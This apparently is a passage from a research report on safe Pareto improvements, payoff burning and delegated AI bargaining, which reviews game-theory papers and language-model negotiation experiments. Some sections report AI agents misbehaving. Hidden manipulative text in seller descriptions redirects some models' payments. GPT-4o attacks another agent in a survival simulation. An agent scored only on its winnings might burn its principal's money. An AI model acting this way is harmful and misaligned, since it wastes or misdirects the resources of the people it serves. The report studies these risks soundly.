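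*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works through a dispute in which the parties don't need to agree even on that. Melting ice has opened a seaway between countries A and B. Each country can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement.

If only one country claims the whole seaway, it gets −10 because of international outrage, and the other gets 10. A country always does better by announcing a claim to the disputed part than by claiming the whole seaway, so both countries claim only the disputed part by default. If both do so by announcement, they get (2, 2). If only A sends its navy, they get (5, 0), and if both do, they go to war and get (−10, −10).

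The countries would get the highest possible total payoff, 7, if both claimed the whole seaway and only one sent its navy. The country that sent its navy would get 8 and the other would get −1. But if each country expects to win 5 in the original dispute, no single agreement satisfies both.

Instead, they can agree to play a token game. Each country secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. They have committed in advance to respond to each combination with a particular lottery over real actions:

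| Written choices | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | Lottery over real actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | (2, 2) | (3.2, 3.2) | 40% chance of (8, −1), 40% of (−1, 8), 20% of (2, 2) |
| Only A sends its navy | (5, 0) | (5, 2) | 2/3 chance of (8, −1), 1/3 of (−1, 8) |
| Only B sends its navy | (0, 5) | (2, 5) | 1/3 chance of (8, −1), 2/3 of (−1, 8) |
| Both send their navies | (−10, −10) | (−4, −4) | Coin toss between (2, 2) and war |

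Every original payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2. This rescaling doesn't change what either country wants to do. In both games, for example, a country gains by choosing its navy only if it thinks the probability that the other will do the same is below 3/13. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the countries would make the same choices in both games. Given that assumption, neither country can lose by switching to the token game, whatever it expected to happen in the original game.

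### Why the token game has to waste something

If both countries write "announcement", they get 3.2 each. They could get 3.5 each by tossing a coin between (8, −1) and (−1, 8), so the token game wastes 0.6 in total, and no rescaling avoids this.

Suppose a rescaling changes the payoffs of A and B to m_A v + b_A and m_B v + b_B, where m_A and m_B are positive. Both countries prefer mutual restraint to war in the original game, so they still prefer it after rescaling. The token version of war therefore can't be efficient. Even without war, the other three outcomes can't all have a total of 7. That would require

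$$5m_A+b_A+b_B=b_A+5m_B+b_B=2m_A+b_A+2m_B+b_B=7$$

The first equality makes the two scales equal, so the second becomes 5m = 4m, which is true only if m is zero. But m can't be zero, because then the countries would no longer care what they wrote.

The waste after mutual restraint can't be less than 0.6 either. A country that would have won 5 must still get at least 5, which leaves at most 2 for the loser. Raising the loser's payoff from 0 to 2 while keeping the winner's at 5 compresses the scale to 0.6, and more compression would make the winner worse off. If both countries have the scale m, the total after mutual restraint is m lower than the total when one country wins, so it is at most 7 − 0.6 = 6.4. Using different scales doesn't raise this limit.

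If the countries replaced (3.2, 3.2) with (3.5, 3.5) and left the rest of the token game alone, the game would no longer be safe for both of them, though the change might well reduce the risk of war. Announcing would be more attractive, so a country would choose its navy only if it thought the probability of the other doing so was below 1/5. A country that put this probability at 22% would have sent its navy in the original game and might have won 5. In the altered game it would announce, and it might get only 3.5.

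Lotteries supply the inefficient outcomes that the token game needs. After two naval choices, however, the countries would still have to go to war half the time. If they could burn payoff, each could take 3.5 and burn 7.5, which also gives (−4, −4) but without fighting.

Suppose instead that a treaty lets the countries divide the 7 in any fixed proportion, but they can't use lotteries or burn anything. They can still produce (5, 2) and (2, 5), but not (3.2, 3.2), so they would have to leave mutual restraint at (2, 2). Since 2 lies between a country's payoffs of 0 and 5, any rescaling that keeps the 2 fixed would lower either the 0 or the 5, which leaves the original game as the only option. If the countries could also burn payoff, the scheme would work, because each could take 3.5 and burn 0.3 to reach 3.2. Without the treaty, burning could not replace the lotteries, because no single outcome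 of the original game improves on (5, 0).

The countries also have to agree on which token game to play. Instead of 0.6v + 2, they could use the same kinds of lottery to add 1 to every payoff. This version gives (6, 1) when only A chooses its navy, (3, 3) when both show restraint and (−9, −9) when both choose their navies. A country that is sure of winning prefers this version, since it would get 6 instead of 5. A country that fears war prefers 0.6v + 2, since it would get −4 in a war instead of −9. If both are sure of winning, they will choose to add 1, and each will get −9 in the war that follows.

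### When lotteries are not enough

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which the players need to burn payoff even though they can use lotteries. Two of the default outcomes have payoffs (6, 2) and (4, 0). The players can also reach (5, 5), but only through actions they would not choose by default.

The outcome (6, 2) is efficient, so a safe improvement must leave it unchanged. Some of player 2's other default payoffs are above 2 and some are below, so player 2's payoffs can't change, because any rescaling that keeps 2 fixed would lower one of them. Player 1's payoffs can move halfway towards 6, which turns (4, 0) into (5, 0). No lottery gives player 1 more than 4 while keeping player 2 at 0, so the players can reach (5, 0) only if player 2 burns some payoff. For example, they could choose (5, 5) and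 have player 2 burn all 5.

This is own-payoff disposal in the strict sense, and it benefits only the other player. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, with two players, if lotteries alone allow no safe improvement through a token game, adding the ability to burn payoff never creates one that benefits both. Player 2 loses nothing by agreeing to the scheme, but it has no reason to agree and might ask for a share of player 1's gain.

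If the players can pay each other, burning adds nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested these schemes on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Burning and payments both made safe improvements substantially more common, and payments had the larger effect. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one improvement, because they could argue over how to redistribute the gains.

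The players may be able to sell the payoff they would otherwise waste. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each player −9, and the players' payoffs in every other outcome total 6. The players agree that, if their written choices would lead to a crash, they will both swerve instead and each pay 12 to an outsider. Swerving gives them 3 each, so they still end up with −9 each and their incentives don't change. They sell the right to this payment before they play. If the buyer expects each player to choose "crash" with probability 1/6, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the players share that price. The scheme requires a buyer who can't influence how they play.

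### Giving up an action

Sauerberg and Oesterheld use the term disarmament for giving up an option, which can sometimes be enough to make a safe improvement. In their example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the text. Doing so always benefits her, so Bob insists on a simple contract that limits the damage but is less useful to both. If both make low demands, each gets a payoff of 3.

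Suppose Alice can credibly promise not to use loopholes, perhaps because her friends would shun her if she broke her word. Bob can then accept a more complicated contract, and if both make low demands, their payoffs are (4, 4). They still have to bargain over their demands, but each gets exactly 1 more than before whatever the two of them demand, even if they deadlock.

B gained at A's expense when it let its software licence lapse, but Alice's promise benefits both sides because it removes Bob's reason for a wasteful precaution. The example has a gap, though, because with the published payoffs Bob does equally well with either type of contract once the loopholes are gone, so he needs some small reason to prefer the complicated one. If he still insisted on a simple contract, low demands would give Alice only 2, less than she would have got without the promise.

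Deciding whether a game has a disarmament of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Checking a proposed disarmament is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. However, a computer can find token games with lotteries in polynomial time.

### Programs that renegotiate

A token game requires a joint agreement before play. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines whether agents would each choose a safe improvement on their own. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action.

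Their example has two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 gives the principals payoffs of (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3) and slot 3 gives (1, 1). If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal might submit a program that always demands that principal's favourite slot, believing that the other's program will probably yield to a fixed demand. If both principals do this, they never meet.

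A renegotiation program adds a fallback to whatever program the principal would have submitted:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its original program.
2. If the other program can renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both followed their original programs.
3. If that outcome is inefficient, each program proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both players.
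4. If the proposals match, the programs carry out the proposal. Otherwise, they follow their original programs.

Here, both programs could propose slot 3 if they would otherwise propose different slots. This agreement is deliberately inefficient, since a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each principal an average payoff of 2.

The players might still fail to match their proposals. In a more flexible version, each program announces a set of outcomes it accepts, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. The players have to use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because they can offset any difference between rules by changing the sets their programs announce.

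#### The payoff floor

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this version guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, that minimum is 1 for each player.

Suppose the original programs would lead to (0, 0). Player 1 can add to its set all outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and itself at least 1, which run from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Player 2 can add the outcomes from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two additions overlap at (1, 1), so the players can no longer end up with less than that.

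Player 1's addition should be safe because it offers player 2 no more than player 2 would get by conceding slot 1, so player 2 gains nothing by bargaining harder for it. If player 1 offered more, player 2 might refuse slot 1 to get the better offer. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no higher floor is possible in general, because some players' beliefs give them no reason to offer more.

The floor is valuable if conceding is much better than conflict. Macé and colleagues point out that two powers that would both rather yield to any demand than be annihilated would avoid annihilation. The floor is worthless in the seaway dispute, because each country's lowest efficient payoff equals its payoff from war, −10. One efficient outcome gives A 10 and B −10, and another gives the reverse.

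#### What the payoff set must contain

Player 1's added outcomes are those it could reach by taking slot 1 and discarding up to 2 units of its payoff. They form an edge of the comprehensive hull, like the edges that appeared when A could delete credits after a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The proof works only if these outcomes are available.

DiGiovanni and colleagues ensure this by assuming that players can choose from a continuous range of actions. They justify the assumption by noting that players could randomize jointly. With two players, lotteries are enough. For example, they can reach (1, 1) without slot 3 by tossing a coin to decide whether to meet and, if they do, tossing another to choose between slots 1 and 2.

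With three agents, lotteries may not be enough. In the cluster problem, where two firms wanted the same block of computing time, every efficient agreement gives C a payoff of exactly 1 but may give A or B nothing. The floor is therefore (0, 0, 1). No lottery can produce these payoffs, because C's payoff always equals the sum of A's and B's. If the talks would otherwise fail, C has no suitable outcome to add to its set, and the construction leaves all three agents with 0.

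If A and B can discard payoff, the floor becomes available. For example, A could take the block and discard its whole gain. C would then get its guaranteed 1, while A and B would be no better off than if the talks had failed. DiGiovanni and colleagues state their result for any number of players, but in a problem like this one the result depends on free disposal.

### When agents would accept such schemes

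A scheme that improves on the agents' original strategies may also change which strategies they choose. Suppose the two countries agreed only to make war less harmful, raising its payoffs from (−10, −10) to (−4, −4). A country would then send its navy if it thought the probability of the other doing so was below 3/7, up from 3/13. The token game avoids this effect because it also raises the payoffs from restraint and from losing. A renegotiation program improves only inefficient outcomes, so it has to prevent more aggressive demands in some other way.

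The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two conditions. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand as if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the participation condition. But if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a scheme, it fails the foreknowledge condition and is more likely to conflict with agents that stay out. The Center has not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

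The proof for renegotiation programs also assumes that a player does not expect others to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. This assumption is reasonable if the fallback is available only to counterparts that don't bargain harder because of it. But a counterpart might demand more from every agent that uses safe improvements, regardless of how it uses them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges a related flaw in the published construction. The construction offers the fallback to any program that uses the set-based form of renegotiation, even one that has become more aggressive, so a counterpart risks little by demanding more. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but the center has not yet confirmed that the proof still works. The proof also requires players to commit independently and to verify what each program would have done against other programs. The center's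 unpublished work suggests that the main argument does not need independent commitments, though this also needs checking.

Surrogate goals might require less verification. Suppose A's principal makes A care about losing a worthless file as much as it cares about B disrupting A's systems. B can then threaten to delete the file instead of disrupting the systems, and A will concede just as often. If the talks fail and B carries out the threat, A's principal loses nothing. B has to find the new threat credible and at least slightly prefer carrying it out to carrying out the old one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) contrasts this with committing an agent never to give in, which would harm B. Unlike the ROSE value, a surrogate goal leaves B's bargaining power intact, so B has less reason to resist it.

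Timing may matter too. If A fixed its demands before adopting the surrogate goal, it could make reckless demands, knowing that the threats would soon be harmless. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that an AI system may never change its values without human approval, which would block a surrogate goal if a war had left nobody alive to approve it. It thinks that advanced AI systems will probably adopt safe improvements anyway, but that early commitments could prevent this.

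Oesterheld's more basic objection is that a safe improvement, though better than the original way of playing, might be worse than a third option, such as sending an agent with entirely different instructions. The guarantee that the improvement is better than the original gives the principal no reason to reject that third option. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly answer this objection by allowing any program to serve as the default, but this requires the assumptions about beliefs.

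DiGiovanni leaves private information out of the 2026 model and doesn't expect that including it would qualitatively change the conclusions about safe improvements. The seaway dispute gives some reason to doubt this. The coin toss after two naval choices matches 0.6v + 2 only if a country's payoff from war is exactly −10. If A's payoff from war were secretly −20, the coin toss would give A −9, while an exact copy would give it −10. A's incentives would then differ from those in the original game, and the countries could no longer be sure they would make the same choices in both games.

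## Whether the models fit AI agents that bargain today

The schemes for delegated agents assume that the agents can hold lotteries, verify each other's programs and, in some cases, burn payoff. A real AI agent can do only what its developer, its principal and the platform it uses allow. Six questions about a deployment help to show which models apply to it:

1. What can the agent discard? It may be able to ignore an offer or leave an hour of computing unused but have no way to destroy money.
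2. Can it do so alone? If the other side has to agree, the agent can't use disposal as a threat.
3. Whose payoff falls? In the models, whoever burns something bears the loss, but an AI agent usually handles its principal's property.
4. Can the other side verify it? Lahiri's traders could gain by hiding goods even under a rule that never rewarded destroying them.
5. Can the agent commit to it in advance? Without commitment, A's threat to delete its own credits failed.
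6. Can the agents use lotteries? Lotteries can replace disposal, and they can also undo a promise to burn small shares.

### Four settings

Purchasing agents are the easiest case to check, because there is a published market with a complete list of the actions agents can take. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which assistant agents order meals or hire contractors for consumers and service agents sell for businesses. An agent can search, send a message, propose an order, pay, or collect its messages. None of these actions destroys money. If an assistant buys a meal that lacks something its consumer required, the meal is worth nothing to the consumer, but the restaurant still keeps the payment.

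An assistant could buy a useless meal from another restaurant, which would lower its consumer's payoff without helping the restaurant it is bargaining with. This would be own-payoff disposal for the two bargainers, though it is a transfer within the market as a whole. Such disposal would rarely matter, because the two sides can already use the price to divide the gain as they like. The simulation values a meal at twice its average price. If the average is $11 and the restaurant's payoff is its revenue, the consumer and the restaurant each get $11 at that price, and every extra dollar on the price moves a dollar from the consumer to the restaurant. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions then all set the price at $11.

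In the second setting, two agents each have 10 hours on a shared computing cluster, and unused hours expire at midnight. Each can waste any part of its quota without affecting the other, as A could with its cloud credits. But if the scheduler passes idle hours to the other agent, an agent can't waste an hour by leaving it idle. It could still waste the hour by running a pointless job, which the other agent might not be able to tell from real work.

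Two coding agents that must merge or reject a single change have far less room to discard payoff. Suppose their teams share a codebase, and the change is worth 18 to A's team and 6 to B's. The only possible payoffs are (18, 6) and (0, 0). To lower its own gain to 6, A would have to remove a part of the shared code that only its team uses, which might break B's work. Either agent can refuse the merge, but then neither team gains anything. If the agents could split the change into smaller ones, they would have more outcomes to choose from.

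In the fourth setting, the agents trade through programmable wallets, which are accounts on a public ledger that can make payments under fixed rules. An agent can destroy tokens by sending them to an address that nobody can spend from, and anyone can check the ledger to confirm this.

| | Purchasing with a budget | Shared compute that expires | One code change | Programmable wallets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
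| What can the agent discard? | Options; money only by paying someone | Its own hours | Only the whole change | Tokens, in small units |
| Can it do so alone? | Yes | Yes, within its quota | Yes, by refusing | Yes, if its principal permits it |
| Whose payoff falls? | Its principal's; whoever it pays gains | Its principal's | Both principals' | Its principal's; other token holders may gain |
| Can the other side verify it? | Usually not | Idle hours yes, pointless jobs no | Yes | The burn yes, the owner's other wealth no |
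| Can the agent commit to it? | Only if the platform enforces it | Only if the scheduler enforces it | Only through a merge rule it can't change | Yes, by locking tokens in a program |
| Can the agents use lotteries? | Not among the market's listed actions | Yes, by drawing for hours | Possible, but the teams may refuse | Yes, with a draw both can check |
| Closest model | Bargaining with side payments | The cloud credits, a d-comprehensive set | The take-it-or-leave-it offer and the ultimatum game | The promise to burn small shares |

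The first column follows Magentic Marketplace. The columns for compute, code and wallets describe simple designs, and different permissions would change the answers.

### What language models do when they bargain

Most current AI agents run on large language models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these models with 216 people and with purpose-built "Bayesian" agents, which update their beliefs about the other players' valuations after every offer.

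Three players each start with 10 chips of every colour, in a game with two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00. The players take turns proposing to swap some chips of one colour for some of another, until each has made three proposals. If both of the others accept a proposal, one of them, chosen at random, makes the trade. At the end, a player earns the increase in the value of its chips, or nothing if the value has fallen.

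The table gives each group's total gain as a percentage of the largest gain that would leave no player worse off. No bargaining procedure can guarantee this maximum when valuations are private.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74 | 80 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 62 | 54 |
| Humans | 60 | 59 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 | 42 | 37 |

The players can't throw chips away, and the calculation of the maximum also requires every chip to end up with someone. Allowing free disposal in that calculation would not change the maximum, because every chip is worth something to every player. But the rule that nobody earns less than zero creates a kind of free disposal, because a player already below its starting value loses no earnings by giving more chips away.

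The language models came close to throwing payoff away, which the usual defence of free disposal rules out. In the three-colour game, Bayesian agents gained an average of $3.17 from each of their accepted proposals, compared with $1.21 for humans, $0.44 for GPT-4o and $0.33 for Gemini. With two colours, Gemini lost an average of $0.31 on each accepted proposal, although it was instructed never to propose a trade at a loss. What the proposer gave up went to another player, so the models were conceding payoff rather than destroying it. Qian and colleagues tested each model only against copies of itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much a tougher opponent would have taken from them. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may bargain better.

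Extra options caused larger losses in a restaurant market that Bansal and colleagues ran with 100 consumers and 300 businesses. When they increased the search results per query from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. In theory, extra options can't hurt an agent that is free to ignore them. These agents would have done better to discard most of the results unread, even though this would have given them no advantage over the sellers.

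The same agents also accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time. Threats to strike or burn money work by making waiting worse. An agent that takes the first acceptable offer never considers waiting, so a seller would gain more by answering quickly than by making such threats.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports a different weakness. Buyers and sellers bargained over a price between $225,000 and $235,000. When they could exchange only numbers, every language-model buyer opened at $225,000, and two of the models revealed their limits early when selling. People settled at about $230,000, which all three bargaining solutions also recommend if payoffs are in money. A seller that reveals its lowest acceptable price early gives up an advantage, but unlike B's lapsed software licence, this disposal helps only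 the other side.

Commitment depends on whether the counterpart can change the agent's mind. Bansal and colleagues let businesses hide manipulative text in their descriptions, such as an order to choose one restaurant or a fake warning about its rivals. With GPT-4o and two small open models, this text often redirected every payment to the business that used it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. An agent that its counterpart can control in this way can't commit to anything, unlike Schelling's party that can't be reached.

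### Refusing at a cost and destroying payoff

No published experiment seems to have given a language model the option to destroy its own payoff during a negotiation. The closest experiments test whether models will refuse an offer when refusing lowers their own payoff, or give up some of their own payoff to reduce another player's.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran each model 100 times on a one-round game in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to punish a partner that failed to cooperate. GPT-4o punished 13 times, and OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, only 4 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time and its reasoning version 74 times. DeepSeek's V3 punished 90 times and its reasoning model, R1, 79 times.

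A self-interested player would never punish if there were only one round. In the money-burning model, A's threat was credible only because A expected a better split later. Gemini 2.0 Flash would apparently have carried out such a threat with no future reward, and o1 almost never would have. B would therefore need to know which AI model it was facing, which it could not learn from the payoffs.

In the ultimatum game, the models were less likely to refuse a low offer than the Kenyan farmers in CORE Econ's example, almost half of whom turned down 30% of the sum. The lowest share GPT-4o would accept averaged about 10%, compared with 7% for o1 and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. But *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes several studies in which models reject low offers unless their instructions tell them to act as pure maximizers. The person who writes an agent's instructions may therefore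 also determine whether its refusals are credible.

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) includes a ten-round version of the game with 300 pairs of model-driven agents. The average offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9. Refusals rose to 19.0% in the seventh round and then dropped to about 2%, so they didn't stop offers from falling. If the sum was 100 and an equal split was fair, an agent following Yudkowsky's rule would have refused an offer of 26.9 about 32% of the time.

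Other experiments let models destroy payoff but leave out bargaining. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), seven agents choose how much to contribute to a common pool over 15 rounds, and those that join a group with sanctions can spend one token to remove three from another member. At that ratio, the threat in the money-burning model would be credible for any discount factor of at least 0.5. But the agents can't talk to each other, so they can't say what will trigger a punishment. The experiment also shuffles their labels every round, so they can't recognize who punished them before.

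A model's behaviour may also depend on how the experimenter describes the situation. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put two agents in a simulation with too little energy for both. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the instructions called the situation a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials either way, and the two Claude models never did. The percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials per condition. An attacker could also take the victim's energy, so attacking was closer to theft than to pressing B's button.

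The theory assumes that both sides reason backwards from the last deletion, which is why a threat that A could carry out at most 20 times failed. Language models may not reason this way. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested models from the Qwen 2.5 family on a ten-round game of contributing to a common pool. They cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they kept contributing in the final round even though the instructions pointed it out. A limited threat might therefore work on such models. Teo also describes a benchmark of 25 models in which cooperation collapsed in the last round, so not all models have this weakness.

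An experimenter could test the theory directly by adding an option to destroy money to Rubinstein's game. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) gave human participants a similar option, letting them spend up to 40 tokens to destroy someone else's bonus of 100, with each token removing 5. The experimenter could compare a version in which agents can burn their own money with one in which they can burn 5 of the other side's money at a cost of 1. If AI agents bargained as the theory predicts, with a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer's share would stay at 52.6% in the first version and could rise to as much as 78.9% in the second.

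### When the principal bears the loss

Suppose A's developer scores it only on the share of the surplus it wins. If A burns its principal's money to punish B, A's score doesn't fall. An agent that ignores the cost of burning always meets the money-burning model's condition for a credible threat. Delegation can therefore make a threat more credible than it would be coming from the principal, but the principal loses the burned money if B refuses anyway.

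A principal could prevent this with a spending limit or a list of approved payees. But a counterpart that knows about the limit can then ignore the threat, because the agent can't carry it out. A limit can still help when the agent has to refuse a concession. An agent with no authority to pay more than $16,000 doesn't need the bet that Schelling's house buyer made, as long as the seller can't ask the principal for more.

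*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies firms that delegate supply-chain bargaining. Its experiments separate the effects of a model's capability, provider and prompt, and vary the buyer's private demand, who proposes first and how patient the agents are. Rubinstein's model treats a player's patience as given. A firm that delegates can instruct its agent to be more or less patient than the firm itself is, so the firm chooses part of the agent's bargaining power. The other side then has to judge whether the firm would really wait that long.

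Bansal and colleagues told their assistants to maximize the consumer's payoff, and they attribute the losses in their market to mistakes rather than conflicting incentives. Their results therefore provide little evidence about an agent that would waste its principal's money on purpose.

People may accept some costly choices by agents. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged a refusal in the ultimatum game no less appropriate when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when a human made it. But a refusal gives up money the principal never had, and principals might feel differently about an agent that burned money from the principal's account.

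### Destroying tokens in public

Programmable wallets come closest to giving agents the powers the theory assumes. A can lock its tokens in a program that burns its whole share of a surplus if that share is below 0.6. B can read the program and check that A has no way to cancel it. This removes the main weakness of a spoken promise, that B could try to talk A out of it.

A's program can only act on payments it can detect. Suppose B offers A 0.6 through the program on the condition that A pays 0.1 back from another wallet. A second program could make both payments at once, so neither side would have to trust the other. The agents would end up with 0.5 each, and A's program would burn nothing. To prevent this, A's program would have to cover every channel through which A could return money.

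A burn may also cost A less than it appears to. Suppose a token has a fixed supply of 100 units with a total market value of $100, and burning units doesn't change that total. A holds 40 units and burns 5. The remaining 95 units are now worth about $1.05 each, so A has lost about $3.16 instead of $5, and the other holders have together gained that $3.16. If B holds 20 units, it gains about $1.05 of that.

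Burning a token that an issuer backs with a dollar instead benefits the issuer, which keeps the dollar because it no longer has to pay it to anyone. Schelling would have called this a "transfer cost". It has the same weakness as the house buyer's bet, since the issuer could later create replacement tokens for A's principal, perhaps in return for part of the money.

B can verify the burn but still misread it. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a defender tries to show a challenger that it will fight. If the defender can't commit to a signalling policy, a resolute defender burns just enough money that an irresolute one would not imitate it. If the defender can commit, a burn means the opposite, because the resolute defender does nothing and the irresolute one takes the cheapest costly action. The ledger shows when A set up its program, but not whether A already knew its own type,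 so B may not know which case applies.

Public burning looks more promising for screening reports. *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication* (2024) models a sender who commits to a mediator that passes on a message and burns some of the sender's money, depending on what the sender tells it. The receiver sees both the message and the burn. Public burning requires less commitment than secret burning, and a transparent algorithm could replace the mediator. For the data service that offered priority processing, such an algorithm could carry out the burn that keeps A honest, though a payment to B would still be less wasteful if the wallets allow it.

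### What two published models assume

Han and colleagues study groups of people who share one prediction model, and they add points to the feasible set to make it d-comprehensive. This lets them compare classes of predictors even when neither contains the other. One class counts as at least as good as a second if, for every predictor in the second, the first has one that is no worse for any group. When there are three or more groups, Han and colleagues use these comparisons to state the conditions that single out their rule, a version of Imai's.

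The system usually can't discard one group's payoff without also reducing the others'. Switching at random between the chosen predictor and the baseline would reduce every group's improvement by the same fraction. If the predictor had access to each person's group, it could add noise to one group's predictions, though it is hard to see who would want this.

The assumption doesn't change the outcome of their rule. With two groups and a convex feasible set, both groups can get the same share of their possible improvement without waste. For example, when Han and colleagues predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age, they could give each group 57% of its possible improvement.

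Free disposal would matter for a rule that only minimizes the error of the worst-off group. Suppose the best predictor for group 1 gives it an error of 0.30 and group 2 an error of 0.20, and group 1 can't do better. Free disposal adds the point (0.30, 0.30), which the rule would rank equal to (0.30, 0.20) because the worst error is the same. Han and colleagues prove that, under a strict convexity condition on how the model measures error, the real set has no points of this kind, so in this example free disposal would create a tie that doesn't exist in the training problem.

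Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* concerns agents in distant parts of a very large universe. They can't communicate, but they reason so similarly that one agent's choice is evidence about what the others will choose. Each type of agent has its own feasible set, which contains the payoffs that one agent of that type can produce for each set of values. The expected payoff for type t is

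$$EU_t=u_{t,t}+(n-1)\sum_{t'}p(t'\mid t)\,u_{t',t}$$

Here n is the number of agents, p(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to another agent being of type t′, and u with subscripts t′, t is what an agent of type t′ produces for type t's values.

Assuming that payoffs are the sum of the agents' separate contributions makes the problem much simpler. Treutlein proves that, under this assumption, there is always an agreement that no subgroup would gain by leaving. The assumption also makes comprehensiveness easy to obtain. In one of Treutlein's examples, each agent divides its resources between two sets of values. If each agent may leave resources idle, it can contribute any lower combination of payoffs than those it could otherwise produce. Together, the agents can then reach any lower total by reducing their contributions.

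However, this is not own-payoff disposal by a single agent, because when n is large, almost all of an agent's payoff comes from others. An agent that wastes its resources can deny others what it would have contributed, but it barely changes its own payoff. A type's payoff could fall much only if all agents of that type wasted their resources. Nobody else would see the waste, so it couldn't serve as a threat. The model also implies that an agent that wastes its resources has evidence that similar agents are wasting theirs.

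In the proof about subgroups, Treutlein assumes that those outside a subgroup do whatever is worst for it among the choices that are efficient for themselves, which rules out deliberate waste as a punishment. If they could also punish the subgroup by wasting resources, leaving would be less attractive, so every stable agreement would remain stable. If they instead ignored the subgroup and each followed its own interests, there might be no stable agreement.

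### Are comprehensive sets a good enough approximation?

A modeller can defend free disposal on practical grounds. Agents can usually make themselves slightly worse off, for example by waiting, leaving a resource idle or paying a third party, and nobody could list all the ways. Money comes in small units, and lotteries fill most of the gaps between payoffs. The payoffs that free disposal adds also don't change the Nash solution or Imai's rule, so a modeller who uses either can include them without checking whether the agents could reach them. Where agents can pay each other, as in Magentic Marketplace, they can reach an equal split without wasting anything.

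Limits on an agent's authority weaken this defence. A purchasing agent that may pay only the seller it is bargaining with can't lower its own payoff without changing the seller's. With three agents, an equality rule may give them nothing if they can't discard payoff, as in Roth's example. A modeller would have to check the agent's permissions, because the goods and preferences alone don't show what it can discard.

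Indivisible tasks are a harder problem. The code change has the same payoffs as the take-it-or-leave-it offer of credits, so the egalitarian solution on the comprehensive hull is again (6, 6). With credits, A could reach that point by deleting some. Neither coding agent can reach it, but an arbitrator who relied on the hull would still recommend it.

Language models may not have preferences stable enough for payoffs to describe. The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of payoff, but a language model's behavior can. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the goal was to keep their own penalties low. When the experimenters divided all the penalties by ten, the models did consistently worse. In Vietnamese, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread the small numbers and tried to get the largest penalties. Switching from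 English to Vietnamese often reversed which models did well.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) extends this design to five newer models, ten payoff scales and five languages, with 200,000 decisions in all. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), inducing sadness or disgust made most models more likely to reject unfair offers, even though the offers were worded neutrally. If an agent's willingness to refuse depends on what it read earlier, a single disagreement point doesn't describe the agent well.

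The best way to handle a language model's inconsistency is to treat it as error and measure payoffs by what the principal wants. The feasible set is then well defined, and an arbitrator can still use it to recommend an outcome. It is less useful for predicting what the agents will do, because that also depends on the model, its instructions and the language it works in.

A modeller can easily check whether the extra points matter in a particular case by calculating the outcome with and without them. If the outcome differs, as it does for the code change under the egalitarian rule, someone has to show that the agent can discard the payoff, that its principal allows it, and that doing so does not change the other side's payoff.
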